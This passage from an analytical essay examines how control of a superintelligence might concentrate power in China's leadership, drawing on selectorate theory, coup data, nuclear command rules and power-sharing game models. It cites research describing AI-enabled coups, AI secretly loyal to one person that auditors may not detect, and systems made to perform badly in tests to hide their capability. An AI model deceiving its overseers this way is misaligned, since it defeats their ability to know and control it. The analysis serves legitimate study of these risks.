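The other reading is that Xi still depends on the party and has to work through it. Minzner himself said in a 2018 interview that Xi was not a new Mao, because Mao called crowds into the streets to denounce his enemies and shake the bureaucracy, while Xi was strengthening the party and making it more responsive to his will. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told Reuters that the purges are less about removing rivals than about "building a disciplined system" that can sustain Xi's priorities under later leaders. Cheng Li's account of collective leadership is the fullest version of this reading, but he published it two years before China abolished the presidential term limit.

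The party's size limits what any leader can do. It has more than 101 million members in over 5.4 million local organisations, and Xi can't watch them all. Officials who fear punishment can protect themselves by doing very little. Khaama Press reports that investigators handled 141,000 cases of "formalism and bureaucratism" in 2025, a category that now consists mostly of inaction and dodging responsibility. The leadership punishes officials for this caution too, which presumably gives them another reason to fear punishment.

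Xi also needs people who can do their jobs. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior military posts in August. This probably makes the army less ready to fight, a drawback of the purges that Xi has accepted for several years.

These limits affect how well Xi's orders work more than which orders he can give. A county official who ignores a directive from Beijing may weaken its effect, but he can't make Xi withdraw it. The planners who cut Mao's budget in 1956 had more power than that, but no comparable group is visible now. For major decisions, the personalist reading fits the public evidence better.

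The party still matters, because Xi governs through it and it might recover its power after he dies, as it did after Mao. Perry notes in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* that China's institutions closely resemble those of other communist states, while its policies have shifted greatly from one leader to the next. This supports the view that the leader matters a great deal even when the party stays the same.

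### Who would command a Chinese superintelligence

Several party and government bodies share responsibility for AI in China, mostly for policy, funding and regulation. The party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct national research policy. Xi heads another party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is also the state's internet regulator and registers AI services offered to the public. The State Council issues national AI plans, and the ministries for industry, science and economic planning carry them out. None of these bodies was designed to operate an advanced model or decide what orders it should follow.

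Companies build most of China's leading models. These companies include large internet firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance and newer ones such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Their engineers control the computers and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Several of these firms publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. The state seems very unlikely to let a company do this with a superintelligence.

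A Chinese company would find it very difficult to refuse an order from the leadership. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and large private firms have party committees. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. For a while, engineers could delay an order because they know how the system works, but they would have no right to refuse it.

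The military chain of command is much simpler. China's constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for its work, and in 2017 the party added this principle to its own constitution. In 2024 the army reorganised its cyber, space and information forces and put them directly under the commission. If the armed forces took control of a superintelligence, Xi, as chairman, would therefore have final formal authority over it. By November 2026 the commission had only one other member to advise him.

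The purges have also reached officials in the bodies that link industry with the army. The October plenum confirmed the expulsion of Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister, and Lei Fanpei. Lei had been a senior official in the office that helps the armed forces use civilian technology, according to 최's Korean report, *중 5중전회서 중앙위원 34명 퇴출, 반세기 만에 최대*. There is no public sign that either case involved AI, but their successors have good reason to be wary of refusing instructions.

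China has no known published rule on who could give orders to a superintelligence. Outsiders don't know whether the Standing Committee has discussed the question, at what point the state would take a model away from the company that built it, or whether a major order would need a second person's approval. The army may also have undisclosed advanced models of its own. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't specify how many humans would have to agree.

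A superintelligence built by a company would probably pass through several hands before it reached the army. Executives, ministers and members of the Standing Committee would each have a brief chance to insist on shared control. After the events of 2026, any of them who did so would risk being accused of forming a clique.

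## Whether AI removes the supporters a ruler needs

A minister or general can bargain for a share of control only while the leader needs him. Political scientists have a well-known theory about how many such people a ruler needs and what he has to give them. AI could greatly change how many he needs.

### The price of loyalty

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes every government by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming an essential supporter of the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could easily replace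 a disloyal official.

A ruler can spend money on private goods, such as bribes and protection from the law, which only his coalition enjoys, or on public goods, such as schools and hospitals, which benefit everyone. Suppose he has 60 to spend, and a health service costing 60 would be worth 1 to each person in the country. If he has 30 supporters, dividing the money among them gives each 2, so they prefer the money. If he has more than 60, each would get less than 1, so they prefer the health service. On this theory, a ruler with a small coalition governs badly, whatever his character, because he would otherwise lose his supporters to a rival.

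Supporters have more reason to be loyal when the selectorate is large, because they can't be sure that a rival they help into office will keep them. If the rival needs 30 people and can choose them from 3,000, the average candidate has a 1 percent chance of a place. Someone who already has a place would be taking a large risk by helping the rival.

Suppose a ruler has revenue of 100 and 30 essential supporters, each of whom he must pay 2. He spends 60 on them and keeps 40 for whatever he likes. If AI replaces 25 of them, he pays 10 to the remaining five, who can still refuse him, and keeps 90.

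He might save less than that. If each of the five can shut the system down and nobody else knows how to run it, they are harder to replace than the 30 were, and they can ask for more. If each got 12, he would be paying 60 again. The theory's prediction about loyalty depends on a large supply of substitutes. There are plenty of substitutes for a provincial police chief, but perhaps very few for someone who maintains a superintelligence, at least until it can maintain itself.

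If the coalition shrinks to nobody, the theory stops making predictions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy, because policy depends on how many people a leader has to rely on. A ruler who relies on no one doesn't have to bribe anybody or build a health service, so what he does with his 100 depends on what he wants. So anyone who accepts this theory of why small coalitions govern badly has reason to worry about a ruler's character once AI has replaced the whole coalition.

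The theory has weaknesses even for ordinary dictatorships. Coalitions are hard to measure, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues admit. They expect autocrats who provide public goods to lose office sooner, yet Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore well for three decades. Their index gives him a fairly large coalition (0.75, compared with 0.40 for democracy on the same scale), which would explain his record. But they concede that the score may reflect the popularity of his policies rather than the number of people he needed, in which case it explains very little of that record.

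### Who removes dictators

The people closest to a ruler have been the most dangerous to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik looked at dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the dictator fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
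| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers took part. The table also understates how much rulers depend on their own side, because an uprising often succeeds only when soldiers stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

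The danger to autocrats from insiders fell well before AI could have been the cause. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. Military coups accounted for almost half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but for less than 10 percent in the last decade of the data. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. These are percentages of all exits, including elections and natural deaths, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

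Revolts have since become less effective. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 34 percent of nonviolent movements succeeded after 2010, compared with more than 65 percent in the 1990s. A ruler who acquired a superintelligence today would therefore already be safer from revolt than a typical dictator of 1970, so there would be less of a threat for AI to remove.

### Soldiers, officials, engineers and advisers

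*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even a dictator relies on supporters who can abandon or overthrow him, but that he would no longer need them if AI that obeyed him ran the key functions of the state. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a much fuller account in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They focus mostly on how someone might seize power in a democracy, but say the danger also applies to autocracies and that a ruler could go on to replace even his closest allies.

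Davidson and his co-authors put soldiers first among the supporters AI could replace. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup or have a crowd fired on has to persuade soldiers to cooperate. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would remove that need. Armies would be cautious about such robots, but fear of falling behind a rival could push them to deploy the robots early. Davidson and his co-authors would like military AI to refuse some orders, but they expect commanders to resist giving it that much discretion. In a state where one man already commands the army, there may be nobody to argue for letting the AI refuse.

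AI could do much of the work of the police without any robots, since surveillance, censorship and the search for opponents are largely desk jobs. Civil servants would lose the leverage they get from working slowly or resigning in protest, and workers would lose the leverage they get from striking. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of officers in Ghana who took power, faced discontent throughout society and eventually handed power back. They needed the rest of society to keep the country working, but a ruler with capable enough AI might not need them.

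The engineers who build the AI are harder for a ruler to shut out, because for now they need to use the most powerful models to do their work. Once AI can develop its successors, a few senior people might be the only ones with access. Advisers also matter, because a ruler who plans a purge with their help has to tell them about it, and one of them might warn the victims.

Whether a ruler still needs supporters depends on whom the AI obeys. It might openly put one person's orders first, or it might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. According to the Forethought report, secret loyalty may be very hard to detect, especially for auditors whose AI is weaker than the developer's. A politburo could therefore wrongly believe that it shared control of the AI.

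Most of these replacements would help a committee as much as a dictator. Five men who jointly command an automated army no longer need the conscripts, the police or the party's millions of members, but they still need one another. Selectorate theory suggests that they and their leader would both want a small coalition but would disagree about how many people should be available to replace its members. The leader wants many substitutes so that he can replace any member who causes trouble, while the members want as few as possible. A politburo might therefore unanimously approve automating the army and then fight over who else could learn to command it.

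### People a state doesn't need

The effect on everyone outside the ruling group could be even larger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they need them. Mass education and broad political participation arose partly because states needed educated and cooperative citizens, and even totalitarian states need people to staff the security services. If AI did these jobs, that reason to look after the public would weaken or disappear.

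The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income rather than on taxing their citizens' work. These governments can ignore the public more easily than others can, but Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates still give their citizens generous benefits. In Equatorial Guinea, most people have stayed poor despite the country's oil. A ruler who doesn't need his people's labour seems to have more freedom to treat them well or badly.

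But Gulf rulers are generous partly as a precaution against unrest. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced enormous spending on housing, jobs and wages. A ruler whose machines could contain any uprising wouldn't need to spend money to prevent unrest, so the example of oil states probably makes the future look somewhat better than it would be. On the other hand, a superintelligence might make generosity almost free, as Herd argues, which oil has never done.

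### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on AI and autocratic control concerns facial recognition, a much simpler technology than superintelligence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest in China since the early 2010s with data on what local police bought. After unrest, police in that area bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

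It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather that makes protests more likely and is unrelated to what the police bought earlier. The same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other branches of government had no such effect, so the wealth or modernity of these places is less likely to explain the result.

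The police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff, and the jobs shifted towards skilled desk work. In terms of selectorate theory, the ruler then needed fewer people on the street and more who could operate the system, but was still some way from needing nobody.

The study also found that two years after a company's first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, the company was producing about 49 percent more software, including commercial products. So repression and innovation may support each other, and an autocracy wouldn't necessarily have to choose between a strong AI industry and tight control.

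Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also measured protest, whereas in Svolik's figures insiders have removed more than six times as many dictators as uprisings have. Cameras that prevent protests may do little to stop a defence minister from removing the leader, although the leader could use similar tools to watch his colleagues' meetings and messages.

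In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six such systems in six countries, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. They relied on public sources, which leave gaps where the systems are secret. They found that authoritarian uses resulted from choices by developers, administrators and users, so all three groups still had some influence over what the systems did.

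People who could object often don't. Sania and colleagues note, for example, that users fail to follow the procedures meant to ensure human oversight. A policeman who approves every name the computer gives him is still part of the system, but he does not restrain the ruler. Counting the people a ruler needs therefore overstates the resistance he will meet, as the Central Committee's votes in 1937 also suggest.

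### How far 2026 systems are from replacing them

The Forethought report, published in April 2025, assumed AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and public administration, which it said was far beyond anything then available. The gap has since narrowed unevenly, and by a lot in hacking. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Only the company's staff, a small set of customers and selected partners working on cyber defence got access, so a few people briefly controlled who could use an important capability, which is one of the risks the report describes.

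Automation of physical work is further behind. As of late 2026, no army is known to have replaced its infantry with machines. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people still direct most of the drones, and many more people build, repair and supply them. A robot soldier would also have to guard prisons, search flats and recover its own vehicle when it gets stuck.

Cost would probably not stop a rich state for long, but today's robots can't do a guard's work. The Forethought report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Staffing 100,000 guard posts around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year at $18 an hour and under $1 billion at the lower rate.

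Officials fall somewhere in between. Current models can draft a regulation, summarise a case file or flag a suspicious payment. Running a ministry also requires getting people to comply, handling situations that no written rule covers and making sound decisions for months without supervision. Most AI benchmarks test coding, mathematics and other tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they are a poor guide to how soon a ruler could dismiss his civil service. In 2026 he would still need nearly all of his soldiers and most of his officials. A superintelligence could change that quickly by designing better robots and running the factories, but building the factories would still take time.

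### New people to depend on

A ruler who replaces his generals with AI would still depend on other people for a while, but they would be a smaller and more technical group. He would have to trust whoever trained the AI, runs the data centres and supplies the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and foreign governments can cut off the supply, as the United States has tried to do to China since 2022.

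How much power these people would have depends on how quickly their refusal would harm the ruler. A soldier who won't fire has an effect at once. If a foreign supplier stops selling chips, the ruler still has the ones he already bought, which may work for years. A technician who can switch off a data centre has more immediate power, but he works in a building that the ruler's guards can surround. The engineers who train the model might have the most power, because they could change whom it obeys without anyone noticing. The ruler would therefore have reason to watch them closely and replace them as soon as he could.

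A stronger objection is that no ruler would control the AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that states can't hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democratic ones. He compares it to air pollution, which even the most autocratic government can't stop at its borders. But he is mostly writing about accountability to the law, and a dictator can do without that in his AI, as he usually does in his secret police. The objection holds if the AI ignores the ruler himself, but then it isn't aligned in the sense used here.

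The AI might also refuse certain orders because its developers trained it to. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law and ordinary ethics. This seems a fair expectation in a democracy, but in a party state the leadership writes the law, so a law-abiding AI would protect the public only as far as the law did. It might still protect the leader's colleagues, for example if party rules required a vote before any of them could be arrested and the AI wouldn't act without one.

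Even an obedient AI can have bad information. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) deals with the distortion of information in autocracies, an old problem that AI wouldn't solve at once. An AI that relied on inflated harvest reports like those of the Great Leap Forward would at first reach the same wrong conclusions as Mao's planners, and reach them faster. Local officials therefore keep some power as long as the AI depends on their figures. A superintelligence with satellite images and access to every bank account would soon catch most officials who misreport, and by then their reports might not matter much.

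These objections mainly concern the years before a ruler has a superintelligence that can maintain itself, defend itself and supply its own factories. None of them shows that he would still need human supporters afterwards.

### While the replacement is under way

A ruler can't dismiss all his supporters at once. As he came to depend on them less, there would be a period when some of them could see their value falling and could still act to stop it.

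In the earlier example of a possible coup, going along with the ruler was worth 5 to each ally, a successful coup was worth 10 and a failed one nothing, so a coup was worth trying only if its chance of success was above 50 percent. Suppose the allies now see a 60 percent chance that the ruler will discard them, and leave them with nothing, once machines can do their jobs. Going along is then worth only 2 (40 percent of 5), so a coup is worth trying at any chance above 20 percent. If the chance of success is 45 percent this year and falls by five points a year as the machines arrive, allies who expect to be discarded have about five years to act, with the best chance at the start, while allies who trust the ruler will never act.

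Partial automation could be more dangerous for a ruler than either having no AI or having complete control of it. He has reasons to hide the automation, to promise his supporters pensions, and to move slowly enough that no single step provokes them. His supporters will find these promises hard to believe because nobody could enforce them later.

A ruler's survival also depends on which supporters feel threatened. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) adds purges to selectorate theory. In its models, a ruler concedes more to his supporters when they are all about equally uncertain of their positions, and is more likely to survive when some are much more uncertain than others. Automating one service at a time would make their uncertainty uneven. If the army came first, the generals would be alarmed while the engineers and the security police felt safe, or even hoped to gain. The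 generals might do best to convince the security police that they were next. The models also imply that supporters can gain from making one another's positions less secure, since a ruler has to concede more when everyone is nervous. These effects are weaker in large coalitions, so they should become stronger as automation shrinks the coalition.

A ruler might not need many machines to get through this period. In his AXRP interview, Davidson describes the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most wait to see who is winning. Plotters with a tenth of the army can therefore win over the rest by seizing the radio station and announcing that the army supports them, as long as nobody contradicts them.

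Machines would disrupt this process because a radio broadcast wouldn't make them change sides. A few thousand robots that kept defending the palace would show every hesitating officer that the coup had not yet succeeded. Davidson similarly argues that an attacker would need only 10 percent of the military's AI systems to obey him if the other 90 percent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A small automated force could therefore protect a ruler from his colleagues, or let whichever colleague controlled it seize the state.

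If so, a ruler could become safe from a coup long before he could govern without people. He would still need officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on. They could slow his plans or carry them out badly, but they could no longer remove him, which is roughly the position Xi's county officials are already in. In the meantime, the ruler could keep replacing his officials and engineers.

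His colleagues could avoid this by demanding joint control of the first automated units while most soldiers were still human and could back them up. But they could find it difficult to tell when to act. The Forethought report warns that leaders might conceal how capable their systems are, and might even have a system deliberately perform badly in tests. If Politburo members thought they had five years but had only one, they would wait too long.

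## Whether a committee can keep shared command

Suppose the members of a politburo act in time, while most soldiers are still human, and agree to command the superintelligence together. The agreement would still have to last after the AI had replaced the soldiers who could enforce it.

### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

Boix and Svolik (2009) explain in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that a ruling group has no court to enforce its bargains, because any authority strong enough to enforce them would limit the power its members want to keep.

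In one model, a dictator shares power because he doesn't have enough to rule alone. Suppose it takes 60 percent of the power in a country to govern it, and he controls 35 percent. He needs allies who control another 25 percent, and he has to give them something in return. If his own share reaches 60 percent, he can drop them. Sole command of a superintelligence would put almost anyone above that threshold.

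A member who gained sole command would never need to share it again, so only his character would make him keep his earlier promises. Each member knows this about the others, so even one who would happily share forever has a reason to seize command first. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) include enforcement in their definition of power-sharing, so an agreement that only divides the benefits wouldn't qualify.

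### Three ways to divide command

A committee could have one system that acts only when the members jointly authorise it, one system that follows a written charter, or a separate system for each member.

| | Joint authorisation | Written charter | Separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block an order | Any member whose approval the rule requires | The system, if the order breaks the charter | Nobody directly, though the others can resist |
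| Who can act alone | Nobody | A member, within any area the charter gives him | Every member |
| Who can change the rules | Whoever can replace the approvers or retrain the system | Whoever the charter says can amend it, or anyone who can retrain the system | Each member, for his own system |
| What happens when a member dies or his colleagues expel him | Command freezes, or fewer people share it | The charter says who replaces him | Someone inherits or seizes his system |

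Joint authorisation looks safest, but it would be hard to use for everything. Seven men can't approve each of the thousands of tasks a superintelligence would carry out every day. They would approve broad programmes and leave the details to somebody's office. Stalin built his power through an office like that, which handled routine appointments. The members would also need equal access to advice. If one of them could consult the superintelligence privately, he could ask it how to outmanoeuvre the others, even if it wouldn't act without their approval.

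Expulsion is a bigger weakness. If an AI had required the approval of every sitting member of China's Central Military Commission, the purges since 2022 would have reduced the number of other people whose consent Xi needed from six to one. A rule requiring joint approval therefore protects the members only if expelling or replacing one of them is at least as hard as giving a major order.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, address a similar problem between states. They propose AI chips that enforce rules about what they will compute, and that accept new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers signs them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But then one approver could demand concessions by threatening to withhold its signature and let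 everyone's chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules, while still requiring every approver to agree to new ones. A politburo could copy this, so that one stubborn member could block a change without being able to shut down the government.

A charter means the members don't have to approve everything, but someone has to decide how to interpret it. Forethought gives the example of military robots whose makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots carry out his illegal orders. A party charter that required both "collective leadership" and respect for the general secretary's authority would have the same flaw. It would need to specify whom the system obeys when the members disagree about the charter itself.

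It is also hard to write a rule that blocks bad amendments. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could precisely define a change that unfairly disadvantages one party. A committee would probably have to settle for something cruder, such as a list of protections that no vote can remove.

Separate systems leave no single command for someone to seize, but their safety depends on a balance of power, which is affected by the number of members. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) found in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* that under majority rule a ruling group of three can hold together by itself, like the three men left after Beria's removal in the earlier example. A group of two generally can't, because the stronger member can get rid of the weaker one.

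Three members are safe from one another only while none is stronger than the other two combined. AI systems that improve themselves could turn a lead of a few weeks into a very large one. A death could also upset the balance overnight, since whoever took over the dead member's system would have two.

### Nuclear command as a comparison

Governments have decades of experience dividing control over nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, found that rules requiring two people to act together are common along the chain of command, but that several states give one leader the legal authority to order the weapons' use.

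In August 1945, President Truman learned that the US military planned to drop a third atomic bomb, and he told its leaders not to use another without his explicit approval, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025). The president still has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Once he orders one, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop it, according to *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017).

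Other states seem to come closer to joint command, though secrecy makes the details uncertain. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 DECISION MAKING*, reports that three Russian officials carry the equipment to authorise a strike and that at least two of them must authorise it, but outsiders don't know whether the president must be one of them. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. When one person holds both offices, another minister takes the second role.

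China appears to require approval from the heads of two bodies, but when Wellerstein wrote, the same man headed both, so the second approval added nothing. He concludes that no system should let one person hold two roles that are meant to check each other. This applies to a politburo whose general secretary also chairs the military commission.

Wellerstein also discusses a proposal that the American president should need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, unless nobody can reach them in a crisis. That exception makes sense against a foreign attack, but in a politburo it would reward a leader for making his colleagues unreachable. The opposite rule, under which the system does nothing until the committee fills an empty seat, removes that reward but could leave the country undefended. Nuclear planners face the same trade-off between making sure a weapon always fires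 on a proper order and making sure it never fires without one.

The comparison also fails because a nuclear launch is a single, rare act, while a superintelligence would take orders all day. A launch requires a crew as well. Lewis and Tertrais stress that the leader has the authority to order a launch, while people much lower down have the physical ability to carry it out. With an AI, one person might have both the authority to give an order and the ability to carry it out.

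The largest difference between nuclear weapons and a superintelligence is that nuclear weapons are almost useless against colleagues. A president can't use a missile to arrest a rival, read his messages or win over the army, so sole authority over the arsenal has never made an American president safe from losing office. Someone with sole command of a superintelligence could do all of those things. Officials have followed two-person rules for nuclear weapons for decades, but that doesn't show they would follow such rules if breaking them brought permanent power.

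### When a grab pays

Suppose two members, A and B, share command. Each values his share at 6 and sole command at 10. If only one tries to take over and the safeguards catch him, he gets nothing and the other keeps his 6. If he succeeds, he gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both try at once, they fight and each gets 4 on average. The table shows what A can expect. B's position is the same with the roles reversed.

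| Chance of catching a grab | Both share | Only A grabs | Only B grabs | Both grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 4 |

If the safeguards catch only 20 percent of grabs, A and B each do better by grabbing, whether the other grabs or shares. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both grab and get 4 each, although sharing would have given them 6 each. If the safeguards catch 80 percent, each does better by sharing, regardless of what the other does.

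If they catch half of grabs, A should share if he expects B to share, but grab if he expects B to grab. Two members who meant each other no harm could therefore still fight because of a rumour. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between countries to build superintelligence is also a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, sharing can hold once the chance of catching a grab is above 40 percent, and once that chance is above about 67 percent, sharing no longer depends on trust.

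The required level of detection depends heavily on how much more sole command is worth than a share. If A values sole command at 30 instead of 10, it rises from 40 percent to 80 percent. A member who wants comfort has little to gain from sole command, because a superintelligence could make all the members rich. A member who wants to remake the country, or who thinks his colleagues are about to arrest him, would value it far more.

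Good detection can still fail eventually, and a single successful attempt to seize sole control would end the committee's shared command. If the safeguards catch 95 percent of attempts and somebody makes one every ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds within a century is about 40 percent.

Aarne and Petrie use a similar model for two states that have agreed to limit AI development. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning a race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and q the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if W × (1 − p) × q is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, q has to be below 74 percent, and they think quick detection of violations could plausibly keep it that low.

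A politburo with an aligned superintelligence would probably have less protection than these states. The states hold back partly because they could lose control of the AI, and alignment rules that out. If p is zero and sole command is worth twice a half share, the agreement holds only if q is below 50 percent, so any advantage from moving first would break it. A civil war between members could still be disastrous, so p wouldn't be zero, but the members would have less to fear from a fight than two states racing to build an AI that neither fully understands.

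The model also supports an argument for separate systems. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that rely on inspection with agreements that chips enforce. Under inspection, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once. If the chips enforce the rules and one side finds a way out, its rival remains restricted and may fall far behind. They therefore think inspection would probably be more stable. Politburo members who had separate systems and inspected one another's could also respond to cheating, as long as they detected it quickly.

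### An enforcer that earlier politburos lacked

A superintelligence could enforce the committee members' agreement to share power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI "treaty bots" could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties who don't trust each other. If so, AI could make power-sharing more stable than in any past dictatorship.

Even when a committee meets regularly, a ruler can disguise the reason for an appointment or a troop movement. An aligned superintelligence that reported every such decision to all the members at the same time would make small power grabs much harder to hide. If the system also refused to carry out the ruler's order, the members would not have to organise a rebellion or guess who would join one.

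A charter would also need to protect members who object, as the Soviet Central Committee of 1937 shows. A rule that the police could not arrest a member without the committee's approval might not have saved Bukharin, because members were afraid to object alone. A secret ballot could have helped if nobody could find out afterwards how each member had voted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions that an AI could credibly commit to erasing private information. If an AI counted the votes and then erased them, frightened members could vote against an arrest at much less risk.

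The same paper warns that credible commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. One member might irrevocably instruct his own system to wreck the economy if the others outvoted him. A charter could also be so rigid that the members couldn't fix a mistake they all regretted. The charter would mainly protect the members from one another. Unless they also chose to protect the public, the AI would faithfully carry out a unanimous order for a massacre.

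The members would also have to believe that the system followed the charter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with powerful AI could convince others that it won't trample on them. It suggests writing the promise into the document that sets out how the AI should behave, but notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour and that verifying claims about AI systems is an unsolved technical problem. If the system is aligned, the first problem goes away, but a member still wouldn't know whether the engineers had trained it on the charter he signed or on secret instructions from the general secretary. Each member would need his own experts, with enough access to check.

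He would have to demand that access early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a commitment is most likely to work if the weaker side secures it before losing its leverage. The paper is about humans bargaining with AI, but the point applies equally to generals bargaining with a ruler who will soon not need them.

The ruler has to agree as well, or be too weak to refuse. Forethought argues that even very powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against a coup if they don't know who would end up in control. A general secretary who thought a rival might gain control of the AI first could prefer signing a charter to fighting. One who had already removed his rivals, as Xi largely has in the army, would have much less reason to sign.

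## Whether a bad ruler can be outlived or removed

If a ruler won't share command, his colleagues can still try to remove him or wait for him to die. Autocracies have mostly changed course in one of these two ways. A superintelligence that served the ruler would make both less likely, because it could warn him of plots, guard him and perhaps stop him from ageing.

Waiting for a ruler to die matters most when he is hardest to remove. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers non-monarchs who held power after the Cold War and ruled for at least 20 years. Of the personalist rulers in this group who left power, 40 percent died in office, while protests ousted 20 percent, civil wars 13 percent, and coups a smaller share. If a superintelligence kept such a ruler alive, it would prevent death in office, the most common way his rule might end.

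### What changes when a dictator dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that a death in office rarely brings down the regime. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with autocrats who left in other ways. The table gives the main results, which they summarised in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

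| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

When a death did end the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70 percent of the time. By these figures, only about three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year. (An earlier article by the same researchers, republished as Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, puts the regime's survival rate at 92 percent, so the exact figure depends on the version of the count.)

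Their explanation is that the insiders who outlive a dictator chose to support him and want to keep their positions, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. But the comparison exaggerates the calming effect of death. Rulers who died in office had lasted 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so their regimes were probably more secure to begin with. Some of the other exits were also revolutions, which remove the leader and the regime together.

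The leader's death brought down 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships, compared with 6 percent of those with a strong party or similar institution. On this measure, a dictator's regime is easier to outlive than a party's.

But a regime can survive while its policies change. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a regime as intact if the same group holds power under the same rules, and they don't count how often policy changed. Their closest evidence is in *After Putin*, which reports that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after a long personalist rule, but gives no figure for how much. They suggest that repression may just be returning to normal, since long-serving rulers tend to become more repressive towards the end. Jones and Olken's finding that economic growth shifts after autocrats die also suggests that policy can change under the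 same regime.

### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 left the same party in power, but his successors began to change policy within days. Beria, who took charge of the police, closed the political cases then under way, including one against the Kremlin's doctors. On 26 March he proposed an amnesty, and the newspapers printed the decree the next day. In three months the camps released about 1.5 million people, some 60 percent of all prisoners, according to Tikhonov in *The End of the Gulag*.

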